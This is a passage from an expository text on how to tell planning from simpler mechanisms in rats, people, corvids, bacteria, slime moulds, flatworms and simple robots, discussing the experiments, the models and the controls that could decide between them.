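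The *successor representation* stores predictions about places. For each place, it records how often the animal can expect to visit every other place afterwards, with later visits counting for less. The entry for L1 predicts 0.9 of a visit to L2 and 0.81 of a visit to the cheese. To value a place s, the rat multiplies these expected visits, M, by what each place s′ is worth now, R, and adds up the results:

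$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

In *model-based* planning, the rat stores only which rooms adjoin and what they contain, and works out where each route leads when it has to choose, as the planner C did with its map. This takes the most computation. *Spatial Representations in the Human Brain* places the successor representation between the other two methods in both computation and flexibility.

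Now suppose the rat eats some of the same cheese in its home cage and falls ill, so cheese is now worth nothing to it. The model-free rat still has 8.1 stored for going left, so it goes left. The successor-representation rat now values the left side at 0.81 × 0, so it and the planner both go right at once.

Next, suppose the cheese is good again, but the experimenter shuts the door between L2 and the cheese. The experimenter puts the rat in L2, lets it find the door shut and carries it back to S. The planner removes one link from its map and goes right. The model-free rat goes left, because it has learned only that going on from L2 brings no reward. The rat with the successor representation also goes left. It has begun to correct its predictions for L2, but its choice at S depends on those for L1, which still include 0.81 of a visit to the cheese.

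| Method | What it stores | First choice after the cheese goes bad | First choice after the door shuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Values of actions | Left | Left |
| Successor representation | Expected visits to places | Right | Left |
| Model-based | Links between places | Right | Right |

All three rats would eventually go right if runs to the left kept failing. They differ in their first choice, or in how many failures it takes to change it.

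### Food that has gone bad

In 1981, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson ran the spoiled-food experiment with a lever instead of a maze. Rats pressed the lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind whether they pressed or not. In a procedure called *outcome devaluation*, the experimenters then gave some rats an injection that made them ill after eating the earned kind, and others the same injection after the free kind. When the rats got the lever back, those that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

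Both groups had been ill and had been put off a food, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing led to a food they now disliked. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets, which an animal relying only on stored action values could not do. In a later experiment, Adams found that rats responded to devaluation after 100 rewarded presses but kept pressing after 500, so the same animal may pass the test early in training and fail it later.

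Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, calls sensitivity to devaluation a defining feature of goal-directed behaviour, a narrower use of "goal-directed" than the one that covers thermostats. Seed, Clayton and colleagues, in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, add a second requirement, that the animal change or stop its behaviour when its action no longer affects the outcome. One could test this by delivering pellets as often when the rat doesn't press the lever as when it does.

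Passing the devaluation test doesn't show that an animal searches through possible futures. A rat using the successor representation would also pass, and with a single lever, the rat would only need to know that pressing leads to pellets. An animal may also have accurate knowledge without using it to choose. Seed and colleagues describe starlings that learned to peck a blue key when hungry, for food after 15 seconds, and a red key when partly fed, for food after 10. The timing of their pecks showed that they knew both delays. Given a choice, they still preferred the blue key, even though it meant a longer wait.

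### Blocked paths

A test with a barrier is harder to pass without a mental map. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik trained rats on a raised maze with three paths from the start to the food, numbered from shortest to longest. Paths 1 and 2 shared their last stretch, which path 3 bypassed. The rats learned to prefer shorter paths, and took path 2 when a block stood on the early part of path 1.

The experimenters then moved the block to the stretch shared by paths 1 and 2. If a rat ran down path 1, hit the block and came back, it should take path 2 if it just goes to its next favourite. A rat using a successor representation should also take path 2, since that path had led to food on every earlier run. But a rat that knows how the paths join can infer that the block has closed both, and should take path 3, as most of the rats did.

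Because the maze was a raised track without walls, a rat might have seen from the start that path 2 ran into the blocked stretch. It would still have needed to use what it saw, but not to remember a map. Rats did worse in some other experiments. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which rats needed several runs before they switched to the best shortcut, or failed to pick it from a set of new paths.

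### Rats, people and algorithms in one maze

De Cothi and colleagues compared all three methods with the same animals' choices. Their maze was a square of 100 platforms, each 20 centimetres across, with a reward at one unmarked platform. A black curtain on one side provided a cue to direction. Nine rats learned to find the reward, chocolate milk, starting from anywhere on the edge. Eighteen people learned to find a hidden gold star, worth money, in a virtual copy of the maze, where fog hid everything beyond the adjoining platforms.

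The experimenters then removed platforms to leave gaps that nobody could cross. They used 25 layouts and ran ten trials on each from different starting points, with a limit of 45 seconds per trial. Many layouts had dead ends, or gaps that wrapped around the goal so that the route had to lead away from it first. The three algorithms were tested on the same layouts. The model-based algorithm recorded which adjoining platforms were present as it moved, and searched its map for the shortest route to the goal before each step.

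To compare an algorithm with a rat, the researchers made it follow the rat's path. At every platform, they turned the algorithm's values for the available moves into probabilities and looked up the probability of the move the rat had made. The algorithm that gives the whole path the highest probability fits best. Small differences in the probability of each move become large over a whole path. If one algorithm gives each of 20 moves a probability of 0.5 and another gives each 0.4, the first gives the path a probability about 87 times higher.

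The successor representation fitted best on 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials, and model-free learning fitted worst overall. When the algorithms ran the maze on their own, the model-based one reached the goal most often and beat both species on the first five trials of a layout. People's success rate was closest to that of the model-based algorithm, but their moves looked more like those of the successor representation, so judging by success alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about how they chose.

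One measure did show signs of planning in people. On the first five trials of a layout, their paths were closer to the planner's than to those of the successor representation, and on the last five they were closer to those of the successor representation. This could mean that people plan while a layout is new and then rely on what they have stored. But the starting points also got harder over the ten trials, so the experiment can't separate the effects of practice from those of difficulty.

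The result depends on which algorithms were compared. A fourth algorithm with a better way of exploring, or one that planned in larger pieces such as "go round clockwise", might fit better than any of the three. The three algorithms explored by making random moves and were always given their exact location, which the rats and people had to work out. Rats may also choose a path because it feels safe, and they spent more time than people along the edges. Both species sometimes took a nearly ideal route on their very first trial with a new layout, which an average over all trials tends to hide.

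### Goals that drop out of sight

If the goal disappears from view during a detour, the animal must keep track of where the goal was or have some way to reach it without doing so.

Kabadayi and colleagues review experiments in which an octopus saw a reward behind a barrier and then had to enter an opaque corridor. The corridor ended in two openings, only one of which led to the reward. The octopuses chose correctly in about three-quarters of trials, compared with the half expected from guessing. An octopus that knew the way in half the trials and guessed in the rest would have about the same success rate.

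Jumping spiders have done a harder version of this task. From its starting point, a spider could see prey on top of a tower that was too far away to jump to. To reach it, the spider had to turn away from the prey, walk out of sight of it and choose between two poles, one of which led to the tower. The spiders scanned the layout before setting off and were often highly successful.

The spider may work out the whole route while it looks and then carry it out, or it may go step by step without ever having a whole route in mind. For example, it might run its eyes along whatever connects to the prey until it reaches a pole, and then walk to that pole. Similarly, an octopus might keep to the corridor wall on the reward's side, which would bring it out beside the right opening. An animal following either rule would need to remember little, perhaps only which pole to walk to or which wall to follow.

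A robot experiment modelled on a test for chicks shows that such explanations can work. Each robot detected the goal through a barrier, then had to turn away and pick one of four compartments, two of which led to the goal. It had no map and no stored position for the goal, only sensors and a tendency to explore. Of 24 robots, 22 chose correctly, which is about as well as the chicks did. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that the task therefore doesn't require a representation of the goal, though chicks may still have one.

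Changing the apparatus would help distinguish planning from wall-following in octopuses. If the corridor twisted so that the wall on the reward's side led to the wrong opening, an octopus that followed that wall would do worse than chance. With spiders, an experimenter could hide the layout once the spider had set off. A spider that still chose correctly could not be relying on looking again along the way, although it might have remembered only one pole.

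Recordings from rats' brains give more direct evidence of planning. At a junction where only one path leads to a hidden goal, rats often pause and look back and forth between the paths, which researchers call *vicarious trial and error*. Each *place cell* in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, normally fires when the rat is in a particular spot. During these pauses, cells for spots further along the paths fire one after another while the rat stands still. The pauses come mostly when a problem is new and disappear with practice, as we would expect if rats plan at first and later rely on habit.

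This is the best evidence in this section for something like a search, since neither of the other methods needs to run through the routes at the moment of choice. De Cothi and colleagues mention a study in which blocking doorways in a four-room maze hardly changed where place cells usually fired. In a separate study, however, the sequences that place cells replayed did follow a new layout, as expected if they were part of a search. Still, the firing might accompany the choice without influencing it. To rule this out, someone would have to interrupt the firing during the pause and test whether rats then choose worse after the maze changes.

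### Ravens that saved tools

Planning can also concern events hours away. Some jays store food where they expect to have no breakfast, but sceptics suspect a specialised hoarding instinct, and *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that the result did not replicate in Canada jays. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore used two tasks that ravens don't face in the wild. In one, a raven dropped a stone into a box to release food. In the other, it traded a bottle cap to a person for food.

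Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. After training, each raven chose from a tray containing the useful object and three useless ones, out of sight of the box and the person who bartered. It got the chance to use its choice 15 minutes later. In the bartering task, the ravens picked the cap 143 times out of 144 and exchanged 78 per cent of those caps. In the box task, one female worked out on her ninth trial how to open the box without a stone, and had to leave that part of the study. With a 17-hour delay, the ravens chose and used the right object in about nine trials out of ten.

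In a third experiment, the tray also held a small piece of food that the ravens could eat at once. They chose the stone or the cap over the food in about 73 per cent of trials when they had to wait to use it, and in every trial when they could use it straight away. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that an object with a fixed appeal would have been equally attractive at both delays. They also stress the first trials, before the ravens could learn from the results of saving anything. All eight first choices were correct, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 attempts.

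Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, denies that any of this demonstrates planning. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, shows in detail how ravens could make such choices without it. Lind's simulated ravens learn two quantities. One is v, the value of an action towards an object. The other is w, the value that an object acquires by leading to good things, in the way that a trained rabbit comes to find a click rewarding because food has always followed it. After each step, both move towards the value of whatever came next:

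$$\Delta v = \alpha(u' + w' - v), \qquad \Delta w = \alpha(u' + w' - w)$$

Here u′ is the inborn value of the next thing, w′ is its acquired value, and α is the learning rate, which Lind set at 0.2. The food given in exchange for a bottle cap has an inborn value of 6. On the first exchange, the person who gives the food acquires a value of 1.2, and on later exchanges this value spreads back to the cap. Ignoring the small amount Lind subtracts for each action, the value of taking the cap rises from 1 to 1.9 after five exchanges and to 5.98 after 35, the number of exchanges the real ravens had in training. The small piece of food is worth 2, so under the model's rule for choosing, a simulated raven would by then prefer the cap to the small piece by more than 50 to one.

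A simulated raven therefore gets its first trial right because training has already made the cap valuable. It does not predict what will happen in 15 minutes. Lind attributes the effect of delay to differences in reward. With a delay, a correct choice led to food only after a second encounter with the object, so the ravens were rewarded for at most every other choice, whereas without a delay every choice could be rewarded immediately. The same model, with fewer training trials, reproduced the lower scores of orangutans and bonobos in a similar experiment. A simpler version without w failed because nothing made an object valuable before the food arrived.

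The simulation doesn't match the real ravens perfectly. In the bartering task, the simulated ravens hardly ever took the small piece of food, whereas the real ones took it in about 27 per cent of trials. The real ravens might have done so because they plan but dislike waiting, or because they learn by association and a long delay weakens the link between cap and reward. Lind concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning, which is all a simulation can show.

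### Tests that could decide between the two

Lind suggests withholding rewards during the test, as in devaluation experiments, so that they can't reinforce correct choices. A further step is to make every object on the tray equally valuable. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. Their crows learned to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with its own apparatus. In each test trial, a crow saw one apparatus with meat in it, chose from a tray in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows had earned the most food with the stick in the preceding stage, but it was now always the wrong choice.

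Three of the four crows chose the right tool in 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, and the fourth in 3. The tray also held a ball and a piece of apple, which the crows ignored. Even a crow guessing among just the three tools would get seven or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. A general liking for one object can't explain the three high scores. A more specific association might, if seeing the stone's apparatus made the stone attractive and the effect lasted five minutes.

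Whether it could last that long is part of a wider dispute. In *Sequences and animal intelligence*, Lind and Jon-And (2025) argue that an animal's memory of something it has just perceived fades within seconds to minutes, and that animals remember the order of events poorly. Elsewhere they have argued that this rules out mental simulation. In *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck*, Jacobs, Persson and Gärdenfors reply that the evidence for such simulation in mammals and birds is overwhelming. Even a poor memory for order would not prevent the kind of search C does, because C stores only which squares are next to each other and can work out the route again at every step.

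Boeckle and colleagues propose a more informative control, which applies the logic of the shut door in the row of rooms to future events. After the crow has seen the apparatus, the experimenter removes or destroys it in full view. A crow that foresees the future should then take the apple, because no tool will be useful. If seeing the apparatus has merely made its tool attractive, the crow should still take the tool.

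A devaluation test would work on ravens too. Suppose a stone earns meat and a bottle cap earns cheese, and the raven eats its fill of meat before it chooses and gets no rewards during the test. In Lind's model, eating meat elsewhere doesn't lower the stone's stored value, so the raven should choose as before. A planner should switch to the cap on the first trial. The model currently leaves out hunger, but adding a general loss of appetite wouldn't predict the switch, because it would make both objects less appealing. The model would need to store which food each object leads to.

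## Experiments on cells, slime moulds and regenerating worms

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, has no nerve cells, but it needs a record of the past to find food. It swims in fairly straight runs of a second or so, separated by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It can't steer towards food, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising. Its runs towards the food are therefore longer than its runs away, and it gradually drifts closer.

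The bacterium detects a rise by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. When attractant binds to receptors on the bacterium's surface, they send less of the signal that triggers tumbling. Enzymes then add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which slowly brings the signal back to its usual level. Because the number of tags lags behind the concentration, it serves as a record of the recent concentration.

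Suppose this record moves a third of the way towards the present concentration every second. If the bacterium swims where the concentration rises by one unit a second, the record settles three units below the present concentration, and if the bacterium then turns round, the record settles three units above it. In uniform liquid the record catches up with the concentration, and the bacterium tumbles at its usual rate whether that concentration is high or low.

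In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria compare concentrations over time. They suddenly moved bacteria into a higher but uniform concentration of attractant. No direction was better than another, yet the bacteria swam smoothly for a while, as if they were heading up a gradient. Two bacteria in the same liquid can therefore behave differently because of their pasts, which is enough to count as memory. But this memory holds little more than one number, and it can't store the position of a wall.

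Bacteria can also get stuck even when no wall blocks them. In an experiment in *Cell-cell communication enhances bacterial chemotaxis toward external attractants*, more than 5,000 *E. coli* gathered in the corner of a small chamber and stayed there when the attractant aspartate flowed past the entrance. They were probably following a signal they had released themselves. The bacteria left for the aspartate only after the crowd dispersed, which took about 40 minutes.

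### Cells that solve mazes

Larger cells can compare their front with their rear. The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium* detects a difference of about 1 per cent between the numbers of occupied receptors at its two ends. This is enough to follow a ready-made gradient for about half a millimetre, but not through a long maze. Tweedy, Thomason and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing around corners*, nevertheless got these amoebae through mazes that began with a uniform concentration of attractant, and so with no gradient to follow.

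The amoebae break down the attractant, cyclic AMP, with an enzyme on their surface. As they do, more diffuses towards them from the channels ahead. A short dead end soon runs out, while the route to a large reservoir keeps supplying more. By the time the cells reach the junction, the concentration is higher on the open route's side, and most of them turn that way without first entering the dead end.

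Longer dead ends are harder for cells to detect. In Tweedy and colleagues' simulations, fewer than 10 per cent of cells entered dead ends shorter than 250 micrometres, but 40 per cent entered those longer than 600. The time attractant takes to diffuse out of a dead end grows with the square of its length, so one of 600 micrometres takes nearly six times as long to drain as one of 250. Real amoebae behaved much like the simulated ones. In the mazes with longer dead ends, the first cells to arrive chose almost at random. Later cells chose better because the earlier ones had removed much of the attractant.

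Two controls support this explanation. When Tweedy and colleagues used a form of cyclic AMP that the cells could not break down, the cells made almost no progress. The cells were also mutants that could not make cyclic AMP, so they were not following signals from one another.

The cell produces an enzyme, sensitively compares the attractant concentration at its two ends and moves up the gradient. This is a greedy policy, like B's. Most of the rest comes from diffusion. Because the attractant spreads along open channels but not through walls, its concentration carries information about the routes, much as the labels on C's map did, and no cell has to store a map. If attractant could pass through the walls, the gradient might lead straight into a corner. *“Self-Assisted” Amoeboid Navigation in Complex Environments* (2011) models such a maze, in which a cell that follows the signal precisely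 can get trapped and has to move against it to escape.

Tweedy and colleagues built 16 mazes in which one arm of a junction led to the large reservoir and the other to a small well of attractant at a dead end. When the approach and the dead end were both short, most cells made the mistake of heading for the small well, because attractant reached them faster from there. The researchers called this a chemotactic mirage. In some of the other mazes, cells started towards the small well and then turned back. They were going up the steeper gradient both times, though an observer who saw only their paths might think they had reconsidered.

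### A slime mould's trail

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a single cell with many nuclei that can spread across a whole dish. It is well known for solving mazes, which it does by filling every corridor and then withdrawing from those without food, so it doesn't have to choose a route until it has tried them all.

In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) gave a slime mould a problem more like the cup on the grid. They placed a U-shaped plastic trap on a dish of agar jelly, between the slime mould and a well of sugar solution. The slime mould could not crawl over the dry plastic, but the sugar diffused through the agar beneath it, and the sugar gradient drew the slime mould into the trap.

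As it crawls, *Physarum* leaves a layer of slime, and it avoids slime if it can. Given two arms with the same food at the end, 39 of 40 slime moulds took the clean arm over the slimy one. When both arms were slimy, they had no preference.

In the trap experiment, half the dishes had clean agar. The other half had agar that slime moulds from the same stock had already covered in slime, so that a new trail would not stand out. On clean agar, 23 of 24 slime moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours. On slimy agar, only 8 of 24 did, and the 24 spent on average almost ten times as long going over places they had already visited as those on clean agar.

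The slime might have made the sugar harder to detect, so Reid and colleagues repeated the test without the trap. The sugar was reached by 12 of 13 slime moulds on clean agar and 15 of 16 on slimy agar, in about the same time. The slimy dishes with the trap are also a better null model than a random walk, because they show how often the same organism, with the same attraction to sugar, gets out when its trail is useless. It escapes a third of the time, and a usable trail raises this to 96 per cent.

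The trail works like the marks and pebbles that help simple robots explore mazes. It records where some slime mould has been, but not the location of the sugar or the shape of the trap. *Physarum* does not need to recognise the trail as its own, since it also avoids slime left by other slime moulds. An experimenter could exploit this by laying a strip of slime across the only exit. An organism that remembered its own path would know that it had not tried that exit, but one that only avoids slime should avoid the exit while there is clean agar elsewhere.

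*Physarum* may also have an internal memory. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a 2023 review, describes how the tubes in the slime mould's body thicken near food and shrink farther away. The pattern of thick tubes could record where the food was.

### Learning in single cells

The simplest kind of learning is *habituation*, in which a response to a repeated stimulus fades. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism, contracts when jolted but stops contracting after repeated jolts. According to UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026), it does this with molecular machinery like that in neurons.

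Slime moulds also get used to bitter substances. Audrey Dussutour and her colleagues had them cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine to reach food. They crossed slowly at first, but after several days were about as fast as slime moulds on plain bridges. After a break from the substance, they avoided it again. Fatigue or general damage can't explain the change, because slime moulds used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those used to caffeine still avoided quinine. Dussutour reviewed the field in *Learning in single cell organisms* (2021).

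Even so, the mechanism may be very simple. In later experiments with salt, which also repels them, slime moulds absorbed sodium during training, and forcing untrained ones to absorb it for two hours made them tolerant too. The memory may just be the salt inside the cell. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning as a change in internal state in response to a stimulus, followed by an appropriate change in behaviour towards the same stimulus. A slime mould made tolerant by absorbed salt meets this definition, and a bacterium with extra methyl tags arguably does too.

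*Associative learning* is more demanding because the organism must connect two stimuli, as Pavlov's dogs connected a sound with food. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) recount in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* that biologists long denied that single cells could do this, and that they either failed to reproduce experiments suggesting otherwise or explained the results in other ways. In the 1950s, Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with edible bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. The cells later gathered around a clean wire. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water could have attracted them. Gershman and colleagues think her results deserve another look.

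A more recent claim is that amoebae can be conditioned. *Amoeba proteus* normally moves towards the negative pole of an electric field. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019) describes placing an attractive peptide on the positive side while the field was on. Afterwards, many amoebae moved towards the positive pole without the peptide, and kept this up for 44 minutes on average. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, a later paper by the same group, tracked more than 2,000 cells of three species and found the effect in all three. This makes a fluke unlikely, but replication by another laboratory might still reveal a flaw in the shared method.

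Experiments on associative learning need a control group that receives both stimuli equally often but at unrelated times. Without one, experimenters can't rule out that the shocks might have made the cells react more strongly to everything. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* raises this problem about an experiment in which *Paramecium* seemed to learn that a vibration preceded a shock, although it says there is no reason in principle why molecules in a cell couldn't support such learning. With the amoebae, experimenters could also swap the poles after training. A cell that had merely become set in one direction would keep going that way, while one that had connected the peptide with the positive pole would turn round.

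Claims about conditioning in flatworms, which have brains, show why replication matters. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) reports historical and modern versions of a classic experiment. In one, 18 worms received weak ultraviolet light paired with a shock, and their responses to the light did not increase over five blocks of training.

### Flatworms in barium

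Flatworms matter to Levin's continuum mainly because of how they rebuild their bodies. When a flatworm is cut into pieces, each piece can regrow whatever is missing. The problem space for regeneration consists of body shapes and patterns of gene activity instead of places.

In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (2019), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues kept flatworms in barium chloride. Barium blocks potassium channels, which cells need to maintain their normal voltage. The worms' heads disintegrated within days, but by day 37 the worms, still in barium, had grown new heads that tolerated it. About 2 per cent of transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make of their genes, differed in amount from those of untreated worms.

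At least one of the changes matters for survival, since blocking TRPM channels removed the worms' tolerance to barium. Blocking chloride or calcium channels let the original heads survive barium and become tolerant. The worms therefore don't need to lose their heads to become tolerant, and the loss looks more like damage than a detour.

The 2 per cent is harder to interpret because the new heads had recently regrown, and regrowth itself changes gene activity. The data record for the 2019 study also shows that each sample combined RNA from 25 worms, which hides differences between individuals. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, therefore examined worms one by one and included untreated worms that had regrown from tail pieces. Compared with intact worms, barium-treated worms differed in the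 activity of 132 of 39,721 genes (0.33 per cent), while the untreated worms regrown from tails differed in 1,853 (4.7 per cent).

Some of the original 2 per cent may thus have come from ordinary regrowth, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The later study used whole worms, in which changes confined to the head are harder to detect, and it used a different threshold and an earlier date. Its control isn't ideal either, because a tail piece has to rebuild much more than a head. A closer control would be worms decapitated in plain water when the other worms lost their heads to barium.

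Even a reliable count of changed genes would not show that the worms searched for a solution. A thermostat turns on only the heating when a house gets cold, but it doesn't search for that response. Barium overexcites cells, and flatworms may have evolved a general response to overexcited cells that also works against barium. This possibility affects how to interpret the search-efficiency figures that some writers calculate for flatworms, because those figures use a random search through combinations of genes as the baseline.

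Sampling many worms every few days could help show whether they search for a solution or have a built-in response. If they search, early changes in gene activity should differ between worms, and many should later be reversed. A built-in response should produce much the same changes in every worm from the start. Kapsetaki and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a single worm over time, because measuring its RNA kills it, but groups sampled on different days would still show how much the early changes varied. At the end of their experiment, ten of twelve worms had similar patterns of gene activity, and the other two formed a possible second group. Either a built-in response or a search that usually finds the same solution would explain the similarity.

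### Flatworms that look normal until someone cuts them

Body form can also have a memory. Levin cites deer, in which a wound to an antler can cause an extra branch to grow at the same place in later years, after the original antlers have fallen off. Flatworms allow more controlled experiments.

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut the heads and tails off flatworms and put the middle pieces in octanol for about three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels that connect neighbouring cells electrically. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end, and nearly all the others grew into normal-looking worms. The drug had affected these worms too. When the experimenters cut them again in plain water, up to eight weeks later, almost a quarter grew two heads.

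| Worms before the cut | Treatment after the cut | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | 593 | 25% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, earlier in octanol | Plain water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, earlier in octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, earlier in octanol | Voltage-changing drug | 100 | 1% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100 | All grew two heads |
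| Two-headed | Voltage-changing drug | 102 | 34% grew one head |

The voltage-changing drug makes the inside of the worms' cells more negative. Two-headed worms that the drug returned to one head still regenerated with one head after at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 two-headed worms treated only with the drug's solvent stayed two-headed.

Durant and colleagues also used a dye that shows differences in voltage. In normal worms, cells in the tail are more negative inside than cells in the head. In normal-looking worms that later grew two heads, the tail's voltage resembled a head's, although the genes and stem cells examined had the usual pattern for a tail. The dye reaches only the outer layers of the body. The analysis focused on worms that went on to grow two heads, so it doesn't show how often worms with a head-like tail voltage regrow normally.

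The search for other differences was less thorough. Durant and colleagues checked some head genes in only five of the normal-looking worms. If a quarter of such worms are destined to grow two heads, a group of five has about a 24 per cent chance of including none. The researchers also acknowledge that genes not yet identified could be involved. *A comparative analysis of planarian regeneration specificity* (Cleland, Vu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the difference between head and tail ends to a gradient in Wnt signalling, a chemical system that cells use to communicate. Voltage and Wnt may be parts of one mechanism, but measuring both in the same worms before and after treatment would make the voltage drug's effects easier to interpret.

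All the barium and octanol studies described here come from Levin's laboratory. In Aberdeen, Rajnicek, Ihalainen and colleagues have studied electrical control of regrowth (*Bioelectrical control of axial regeneration in planaria flatworms*, 2019), but the hidden change in normal-looking worms is surprising enough that another laboratory should try to replicate it.

### Goals and obstacles without a maze

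The flatworms have a memory in the same sense as the bacteria. It lasts far longer than a bacterium's, but these experiments don't show that it holds much more information. A two-position switch that determines whether a head or a tail grows at the rear wound could explain why two-headed worms stay two-headed, without storing a plan of the whole body.

Levin calls the stored pattern a target that the worm's cells work towards, like the temperature set on a thermostat. This fits the two-headed worms better than the normal-looking ones. A worm whose target was two heads should grow two heads every time, but the normal-looking worms do so only about a quarter of the time. In their own model, Durant and colleagues attribute this to a weakened signal that no longer suppresses chance variation, which is closer to a faulty switch than to a new target.

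In a maze, an experimenter can test for a goal by moving the food and then blocking the way. Changing the worm's voltage pattern is like moving the food, but the equivalent of blocking the way is missing. An experimenter could briefly stop one end of a two-headed worm from forming a head, then remove the block. If the worm later replaced the structure that grew there instead with a head, without another cut, it would be correcting towards its new form. If it kept the wrong structure, the voltage pattern would seem to determine only which structure starts to form at the time of wounding.

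Even a successful correction would show persistence, not the ability to get round an obstacle. Researchers could test for that ability with a toxin, other than barium, against which the worms' usual changes in gene activity make matters worse. Worms that started making those changes, abandoned them and then recovered would have done something like walking out of the cup, while worms that kept making them until they died would be closer to B.

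## Simulations and robots simple enough to inspect fully

Researchers who study flatworms can never quite rule out that some gene they haven't examined explains what the worms do. Simulations and simple robots avoid this problem, because their builders can know every part of them.

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary robots. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) counts the book as a milestone in the study of intelligent behaviour. Several of the vehicles have a light sensor at each front corner and a wheel with its own motor at each back corner. A wire connects each sensor to the wheel on the same side or the opposite side. Depending on the vehicle, light on the sensor makes that wheel turn faster or slower.

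Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4. In the table, each wheel of vehicles 2a and 2b turns at a speed equal to the reading it receives. The wheels of vehicle 3a turn at 10 in the dark, and light slows them.

| Vehicle | Wires | Left wheel | Right wheel | What it does | Braitenberg's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Same side, light speeds wheel up | 6 | 4 | Turns right, away from the lamp | Fear |
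| 2b | Crossed, light speeds wheel up | 4 | 6 | Turns left and charges at the lamp | Aggression |
| 3a | Same side, light slows wheel down | 4 | 6 | Turns left, slows and stops facing the lamp | Love |

Braitenberg chose the psychological names on purpose. Vehicle 2b contains only sensors, wires and motors, but someone who saw it charge at a lamp might well call it aggressive.

A pane of glass in front of the lamp keeps both of the vehicles that approach the lamp from reaching it. Vehicle 2b drives into the glass and keeps pushing. Vehicle 3a does the same, unless the light is bright enough to stop it before it gets there. In complete shadow behind an opaque board, both sensors read zero. Vehicle 2b then stops, since only light drives its wheels, and vehicle 3a runs into the board at full speed, because nothing slows it down.

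A second pair of sensors that detect walls, wired as in vehicle 2a, would turn the vehicle away from any wall it meets at an angle. In a corner, though, the two wall sensors may give equal readings, and then both wheels speed up equally and drive the vehicle further in. Corners are a well-known weakness of these vehicles. Like the greedy agent B, a stuck vehicle stays stuck because it has no memory.

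A little learning can be enough to get around an obstacle. Kabadayi and colleagues describe a model by the psychologist Hull in which the direct path to a goal starts with a stronger pull than the detour, and each failed attempt weakens that pull. If the direct path starts with a pull of 10, the detour has a pull of 6, and each bump reduces the direct path's pull by 1, the animal takes the detour after the fifth bump. An observer might think the animal had understood the problem. The model explains why animals get better at detours with practice, but it assumes the detour is already among the animal's options.

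### Robots in a test designed for chicks

The robots that did as well as chicks at choosing among four compartments were also simulations, although their designers used measurements from a physical robot to make the sensors and motors realistic. The designers produced the steering rules by artificial evolution rather than writing them, repeatedly copying the most successful controllers with small random changes. They rewarded robots for exploring as well as for making detours, and they limited the controllers to designs that could not hold an internal map.

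A robot that guessed would be right half the time. If the 24 robots are treated as independent, the probability that at least 22 would choose correctly by luck is about 1 in 56,000. This shows more firmly than any animal experiment could that the test can be passed without a stored goal position, because there is no doubt about whether the robots had a map that the experimenters missed.

The robots' success, however, came partly from a long search that had finished before the test began. Selection favoured ancestors that got round barriers, so the robots' wiring reflects the barriers those ancestors met, much as D's table of moves reflects the work of whoever wrote it.

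The result doesn't show how chicks solve the task. Chicks and robots could succeed equally often but in different ways, as people and the planning algorithm did in the maze with removable platforms. Comparing the paths of chicks and robots would help. Another test would be to show a chick the goal, then turn the chick round and keep it in the dark for a minute before it chooses. A robot that relied only on its current sensor readings would have to guess, so a chick that still chose correctly must be using some record of what it had seen.

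In *Detour behavior in evolving robots* (1998), Miglino, Denaro and colleagues evolved simulated robots to make a detour during which the robots could lose sight of the target. Neural networks with memory units did better than networks without them. But Miglino and colleagues point out that the units need not represent the target's position. The units supply an internal signal that changes over time, so the network can keep producing the right movements when its sensors detect nothing.

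A memory unit could act as a timer, for example. Suppose its activity starts to fade when the target disappears, and the robot turns while the activity is above one half, then drives straight. If the barrier is the right size, this gets the robot around it. An experimenter can test whether a unit is a timer by putting the target in several places and recording the unit's activity each time, which takes minutes in a simulation. A timer's activity fades the same way wherever the target was, while the activity of a unit that records position would vary with the target's location.

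### Numbers that sort themselves

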